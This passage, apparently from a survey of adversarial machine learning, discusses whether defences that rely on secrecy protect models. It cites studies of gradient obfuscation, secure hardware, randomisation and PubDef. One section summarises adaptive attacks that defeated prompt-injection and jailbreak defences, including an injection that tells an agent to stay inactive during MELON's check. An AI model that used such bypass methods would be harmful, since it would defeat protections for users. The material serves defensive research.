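- Both attackers should have the same computing time and the same helper models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had teams of AI agents search for prompt injections, and every target they tested resisted less when the agents ran on a more capable model. A gap between two attackers could therefore come from the model that writes the attacks.
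- The target should behave identically in both conditions. To test the value of visible reasoning, for example, researchers should let the model reason every time and hide the text from one attacker.
- The task should be hard enough that neither attacker succeeds almost always, and easy enough that neither almost always fails.

Researchers also need to decide whether to hold the attack text or the attacker's effort constant. *DefenseComposer* (2026) holds each constant in turn when testing combinations of defences against prompt injection. With fixed texts, every combination is tested on the same inputs, so differences in the results come from the defences. In the adaptive tests, the attacker designs the attack for a specific combination of defences and the order in which they are applied. The texts then differ between tests, but only this kind of test can show what the attacker gains from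 knowing the defences.

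## Defences that depend on keeping something hidden

An attacker who knows how a defence works can design an attack to get past it. Many developers therefore keep something secret, such as the defence itself, the model's weights, or a random choice that affects how the model processes its input. Researchers disagree about how much protection this gives and whether developers should rely on it.

### The case against relying on secrets

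In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, likewise assumed in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that the enemy knows the system.

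Kerckhoffs allowed one secret, the key. A key is short, few people need it, and they can replace it as soon as they suspect a leak. The design of a cipher machine is much harder to keep secret. Many people build and repair the machines, the enemy may capture one, and a new design means replacing every machine in use. Designers should therefore make security depend only on the key and judge the rest of the system as if it were public.

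Most secrets in AI systems are more like the design of a cipher machine than its key, because they are hard to keep and hard to replace. Engineers who leave a company remember how its defences work, and a single packaging error exposed Claude Code's source code. A company can retrain a model after its weights leak, but retraining is expensive, and the attacker can still use the leaked model as a stand-in for the new one because the two are closely related.

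An attacker can also benefit from a secret about a model that has only partly leaked. A cipher key with one wrong digit usually produces nonsense, but a stand-in model whose weights are all somewhat wrong can still give a good gradient, as the imitation spam filter did. Secrecy also has a disadvantage for the defender, because outsiders can't report flaws in a defence they can't examine.

### The case for keeping them anyway

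A defence doesn't have to be unbreakable to be worth having. It may only need to make an attack cost more than it earns, or take long enough for the operator to notice it.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that researchers have concentrated on attackers who hardly exist. They say that real attackers use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore given defences against adversarial attacks a low priority. They looked through the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events involving AI, and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

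They also examined phishing pages from a security company's detector, which gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages in July 2022. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the others and found evasion techniques known for decades. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about systems that detect network intrusions, and adds that outsiders normally can't query such a system or get its gradients.

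If most attackers know little about the model, a defence that stops only those attackers is still valuable. When the weights are hidden, a more capable attacker also has to send queries, which the operator can log and block.

The first layers of Facebook's spam filter, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, block large-scale attacks, including those that need many queries. Few events reach the deep-learning model in the last layer. The final decision combines several layers and comes after a delay, so an attacker can't easily tell which change to a message helped.

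*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* argues that most real applications may not immediately need a model that resists adversarial inputs. Current methods of making models resistant reduce their accuracy, and designers can often limit the risk in other ways.

The evidence about real attackers has a serious gap, however. The phishing pages were ones that the detector had classified with low confidence. If an attacker had optimised a page well, the detector would have classified it as harmless with high confidence, and the page would never have entered the sample. The incident database can include only attacks that somebody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues say that they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

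The argument also weakens the case for hiding weights, because hiding them doesn't hinder an attacker who doesn't use gradients. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a hidden detector in as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search as GCG by choosing candidates at random. Expertise is also becoming easier to obtain, since AI agents can now search for attacks, as Kurakin and colleagues showed for prompt injection.

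### Defences that hide how they work

Developers can overestimate a defence that stops attacks only by making the gradient useless. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine image-classifier defences due to be presented at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their developers claimed that they withstood attackers with full access. Seven of the defences worked this way, and the paper's new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

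One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten steps, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the measured gradient is zero and gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow. The new attack used the real encoding to compute the model's output, but computed the gradient as if the encoding rose smoothly. This reduced accuracy under attack from the 50% the developers had reported to 0%.

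The developers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, which means training a model to classify adversarial inputs correctly. They reported 80% accuracy for the combination, but the new attack reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so adding the encoding made the model more vulnerable.

In the developers' own tests, their white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, while images made on a different model reduced it to 67%. An attacker with the weights could have used those same images, so the white-box attack was clearly not the best one available. The paper lists this gap as one of five signs of a useless gradient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers have since treated the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence is sound, although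 the list does not catch every case.

Some defences openly depend on the attacker not knowing how they work. In *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders*, Folz, Palacio and colleagues (2018) placed an autoencoder in front of an image classifier to redraw each picture, keeping only what the classifier needs. In one version, the attacker gets gradients from the two networks together, but the developer then removes the autoencoder and runs the classifier alone, so the attacker has optimised the image for the wrong system. An attacker who learned of the removal could attack the classifier directly, because the attacker is assumed to know its weights, and the classifier would have no other protection.

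### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They chose an attack to suit each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. Some attacks used gradients. Others used a language model that proposed texts and learned from the results, or an evolutionary search that kept the best texts and used a language model to vary them. They also held a contest in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

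| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
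| | MELON | 76% to 95% |

Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Meta-SecAlign's rate, for example, was 2% on a fixed set of attacks. The rates in the table come from different tests, so they don't show which defence is best.

The last two defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a document to a detector model and tells the model to ignore the document and repeat a secret word. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the document instead. The attackers did not need to learn the word. Their text redefined the task so that the model did what they wanted, without openly telling it to abandon its task. The target carried out the attackers' task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as if it had no defence.

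MELON runs an AI agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the material that the agent's tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction must have come from that material. An attacker who knows this can write an injection that tells the model to stay inactive when it is only summarising.

MELON provides a rare direct measurement of how much hiding a defence helps. On Llama-3.3-70B, the attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it. Secrecy helped, but even without that knowledge the search usually got past the defence by luck. Secrecy might help more against an attacker who gets only one attempt.

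These experiments do not show how much harder secrecy makes an attack, because Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken and deliberately ignored how hard it was. Against the detectors, their automated search also received each detector's confidence score, which an operator could withhold. But withholding it would not have stopped the human attackers, who had limited information and still broke every defence they faced. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans 100%. The human figure counts a case as broken if anyone in the contest succeeded, so it does not measure a typical attacker's success rate.

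The researchers recommend that companies tell their own testers exactly how each defence works. A company can do this and still keep the details from everyone else.

### Hiding part of the weights in secure hardware

Many phones and PCs contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor whose contents even the device's owner cannot read. Running a whole model there can make it up to 50 times slower. Several designs therefore protect only part of the model and run the rest on the ordinary graphics processor, where an attacker can copy it.

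Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, tested five such designs on image classifiers. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who asked chatbots to compare two inputs.) Their attacker builds a copy as follows:

1. Find the public model from which the developer trained the target.
2. Replace its weights with the target's wherever those are exposed.
3. Train the result on a small number of the target's answers, fewer than 1% of the number of images in the original training set.

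The attacker then makes adversarial images on the copy and tries them on the target. The table shows results for one classifier, ResNet18, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories:

| What the secure hardware protects | Accuracy of the copy | Adversarial images that fool the target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% | 100% |
| The last layer (DarkneTZ) | 70.1% | 99.7% |
| The largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 74.8% | 100% |
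| A random 20% of the layers (SOTER) | 79.3% | 100% |
| The non-linear steps, with the other weights disguised (ShadowNet) | 78.5% | 100% |
| The whole model | 15.4% | 26.0% |

These four designs gave almost no protection against adversarial attacks. Across all 20 combinations of classifier and dataset, 95% to 100% of the attacker's images fooled the target when DarkneTZ protected it, compared with 4% to 27% when the hardware protected the whole model. The defender did better in a few cases. Magnitude, for example, kept the attack's success rate below 10% in two cases, but a developer could not have known in advance which ones.

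Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness to developers training the whole model on private data before deciding which part to hide. Every part therefore contains some of what the model learned, and the public model provides a good approximation of the hidden part.

ShadowNet disguises the exposed weights by adding a random mask to each filter, a small group of weights within a layer, and then shuffling the filters. But it uses only one mask for every five filters and places the masks themselves among the filters. If a filter is (0.02, −0.01) and its mask is (5, −3), the attacker sees (5.02, −3.01) and, somewhere else in the layer, (5, −3). Subtracting the mask gives the original filter. The attacker doesn't know which pairs belong together, but can try them all and recognize a correct pair by the unusually small numbers it leaves. To undo the shuffle, the attacker matches each filter to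 the most similar one in the public model. This put more than 95% of the filters back in the right place.

Hiding more of the model would help, but how much must be hidden varies unpredictably. To make one small classifier as safe as if it were fully hidden, a developer who hides the last layers would have to hide 39% of the computation on one dataset and 100% on another. The average over 12 cases was 82%, which leaves little reason to split the model into hidden and exposed parts.

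Zhang and colleagues propose a design, TEESlice, that separates the private parts of a model from the public ones before training rather than after. The developer leaves the public model unchanged and trains small additional networks on the private data. Only these networks and some simple steps of the public model run in the secure hardware. The attacker learns nothing new from the exposed weights because they were already public.

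The secure hardware also has to hide the numbers it sends to the graphics processor. It adds a random number to each one and later subtracts that number's effect from the result. For example, to multiply a secret 4 by a public weight of 3, it adds 7 and sends 11. The processor returns 33, and the hardware subtracts 3 × 7 = 21 to get 12. This works because the steps run on the graphics processor are linear.

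With TEESlice, the attacker's copy in the example above reached 10.9% accuracy, and 26.0% of the adversarial images fooled the target, the same share as when the hardware protected everything. The secure hardware did about 5% of the computation on average. The model ran 6 to 47 times faster than it would entirely inside the hardware, though more slowly than with no protection. It lost almost no accuracy.

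TEESlice can therefore only turn white-box access into black-box access, so attacks that need only the final label would still work. The experiment limits the attacker to a few hundred queries in most cases, but someone who owns the phone can query the model for months without anyone noticing. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the hardware protects the data inside it, and don't consider attacks that extract this data through side channels such as timing.

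### Random choices and secret keys

A defence can also change its behaviour at random each time it runs. An attacker may know every possible change but can't know which one the defence will use next.

One defence examined in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* resizes each picture by a random amount and places it at a random position on a slightly larger background. The defence's developers considered it computationally impossible to attack all 12,528 combinations of size and position, and reported that their strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy.

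The attacker doesn't have to try them all, however. It is enough to find a change δ that works on average:

minimise the average of L(f(r(x + δ)), t) over random choices r

At each step, the attacker draws several random choices, computes a gradient for each and uses the average to adjust the image. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, even when an image counted as a success only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. Another defence switched off random parts of the network, and averaging ten gradients per step was enough to defeat it.

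The toy spam filter shows why randomness helps so little. The filter blocks any message that scores above zero, and the attacker had lowered the message's score from 0.5 to −0.1. If the operator adds a random number between −0.2 and 0.2 to every score, the message still gets through 75% of the time, and at least one of two copies gets through 94% of the time. More noise would stop more attacks, but it would also block more legitimate messages.

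Random noise is more useful against attackers who depend on scores, because it hides whether a small change helped. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Square Attack, the random search guided by scores, on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. After 1,000 queries, the undefended classifier got 0.2% of the images right. Adding random noise to each input raised this to 66.2%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 96.3% to 89.2%.

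An attacker can average out such noise by repeating each query. Averaging 100 answers makes the noise ten times smaller, so the attacker needs about 100 times as many queries for the same precision. That may be an obstacle if the operator limits queries, but it is almost no obstacle when the model runs on the attacker's own phone.

A fixed secret key, by contrast, can leak. ShadowNet's masks and shuffle are such a key, as are the secret shuffle and scaling that Tan and colleagues use to protect fine-tuned models. An attacker can recover ShadowNet's key from the disguised weights. The developer could then issue new masks in an update, but they would protect only new weights, because the attacker already has the ones that the old masks hid.

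Data Sentinel has the opposite problem. Its secret word is easy to change, even for every document, but the attack works without knowing the word, so changing it makes no difference. With a good cipher, an attacker has no practical way to read a message without the key. There is no comparable reason to think that an attacker must learn the secret to defeat any of these defences.

### Training against the attacker's likely stand-ins

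Sitawarin and colleagues assume that the operator hides the model's weights, returns no scores and watches for suspicious queries. The easiest remaining attack is to make adversarial images on a public model for the same task and hope that they also fool the target. Their defence, PubDef, trains the target to withstand this attack.

The developer first makes adversarial images on a few public models, then trains the target on both ordinary and adversarial images:

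minimise L(f(x), y) + Σ πᵢ · L(f(xᵢ), y) over the weights of f

Here x is a training image with correct label y, xᵢ is the version made with the i-th combination of public model and attack, and πᵢ is its weight. Choosing one combination at random for each training step worked about as well as more complicated methods.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers used four public models. One had ordinary training, two had adversarial training against different kinds of change, and one had training to cope with blurred or noisy pictures. They then tested the target against 264 attacks, made with 11 methods on 24 public models. The table shows accuracy under whichever attack worked best, for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs:

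| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, best attack | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef loses very little accuracy on normal images. Losing that accuracy is the usual reason companies avoid adversarial training. PubDef also takes less compute to train, because the developer can make the adversarial images once, in advance.

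The defence worked almost as well against attacks it had not been trained on. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.3% against the four attacks used in training and 88.6% against the worst of the other 260. Training against all 24 public models raised accuracy under attack by about one point and lowered accuracy without an attack by about as much. Attacks that used four public models together did no better than the best attack that used one.

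But the defence fails if the attacker has the weights. A standard white-box attack then reduces accuracy to 0%. The defence also does badly against queries unless the developer adds something else:

| CIFAR-10 classifier | No attack | After 100 queries | After 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
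| Ordinary, with noise | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Adversarial training, with noise | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef, with noise | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

With noise, PubDef is slightly more accurate than adversarial training under attack and about four points more accurate when there is no attack. The paper reports that adding PubDef to the noise raises accuracy by up to 24 points, from 66% to 80%, but the difference between those figures is 14 points. These queries returned scores, which an operator following the researchers' advice would hide.

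Sitawarin and colleagues also acknowledge that a determined attacker could train a private stand-in, for instance on labels collected from the target. The natural choice would be a model trained with PubDef, since the code is public and the attacker can download the same public models. Attackers defeated MagNet and SecAlign similarly, by building their own copies of those defences. Sitawarin and colleagues exclude such an attacker from their tests by assuming that the attacker can't train a model, which is the least convincing of their assumptions.

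### Protecting the weights from theft

PubDef and every service that keeps its model on its own servers rely on nobody stealing the weights. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues examined this risk in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND. According to a summary of the same title by the security company Irregular, the report identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the attackers each should stop.

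*Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains the security levels. A developer at SL1 can stop only amateurs. SL3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders who misuse their access, and SL5 is for developers that a government has made a priority target. The speaker says some model weights are still on researchers' laptops, but expects developers to increasingly keep them inside data centres.

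*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) begins to turn the highest security level into concrete requirements. It cautiously defines SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions, whose expertise may be years ahead of public knowledge.

Knowledge about how to build a system is harder to protect than its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) finds 44 ways this knowledge can leak and proposes a separate set of five security levels for protecting it. Weights are files that a company can lock up and count, whereas this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation or by letting another person see a screen. It includes the design of a defence, so a company should expect to keep its weights secret for longer than its defence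 methods.

Stolen weights would give an attacker white-box access, and the company would see no queries until the attacker had a working input. Some targets would become much more vulnerable. PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10, for example, would fall from 88.6% to zero. But where outside attacks already succeed more than 90% of the time, as in most of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, theft would mainly make attacks easier to carry out and harder to notice.

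Theft would also make some attacks unnecessary. Someone who wants harmful answers for their own use would not need a jailbreak, because they could retrain the stolen model to comply, as Wang and colleagues did with an open model. Any separate filters would remain on the company's servers, so they would not block the stolen model's answers. An attacker who wants to harm the service's other users would still need an adversarial input that gets past those filters.

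### A test for defences that rely on a secret

Researchers who test a defence have to decide what the attacker is allowed to know. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* proposes that the attacker should at least know the model's architecture and how the developer trained it, and be able to send queries. The weights and the random choices made for each input may stay hidden.

Developers can apply a more general test by asking what has to stay secret, who already has it, whether they can change it, and what protection would remain after a leak. The table applies these questions to some of the defences above:

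| Defence | What must stay secret | Who already has it | Can the developer change it? | What remains after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the network that redraws images | That the developer removes it | Staff and readers of the paper | Only with a new design | Nothing |
| MELON | How the second run works | Readers of the paper | The wording, but not the idea | The attack succeeds 95% of the time |
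| ShadowNet | The masks and the shuffle | Anyone with the device can work them out | Yes, but too late to help | Nothing |
| TEESlice | The small added networks | Only the developer, if the hardware holds | By retraining them | An ordinary white-box target |
| Random resizing | Each random choice | Nobody in advance | It changes every time | The attack succeeds without the secret |
| PubDef | The weights | Only the developer, if nobody steals them | By retraining | 0% accuracy under white-box attack |

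By this test, TEESlice and PubDef have the most defensible secrets, because few people need access to them and the defences' designs can be public. Random resizing fully meets Kerckhoffs's condition and still fails, so a well-chosen secret is not enough to make a defence work.

Restrictions on what a service returns, such as OpenAI's limits on log probabilities and Google's minimum learning rate, do not need to be secret, because an attacker who knows exactly what they are can still be unable to read the withheld numbers.

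How much the last column matters depends on how likely a leak is. For a rough comparison, take the CIFAR-10 figures for PubDef, which keeps 88.6% accuracy while the weights are secret and 0% afterwards. The best adversarially trained model keeps 68.8% while they are secret. Suppose it keeps 47% afterwards, the figure that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports for an older model of this kind. If p is the probability that the attacker has the weights, PubDef does better when

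88.6 · (1 − p) > 68.8 · (1 − p) + 47 · p

which holds for p below about 30%. A newer adversarially trained model would probably keep more than 47%, and the threshold would then be lower. A company that runs the classifier on a well-guarded server might reasonably choose PubDef, while one that installs it unprotected on customers' phones should assume that p is close to 100%.
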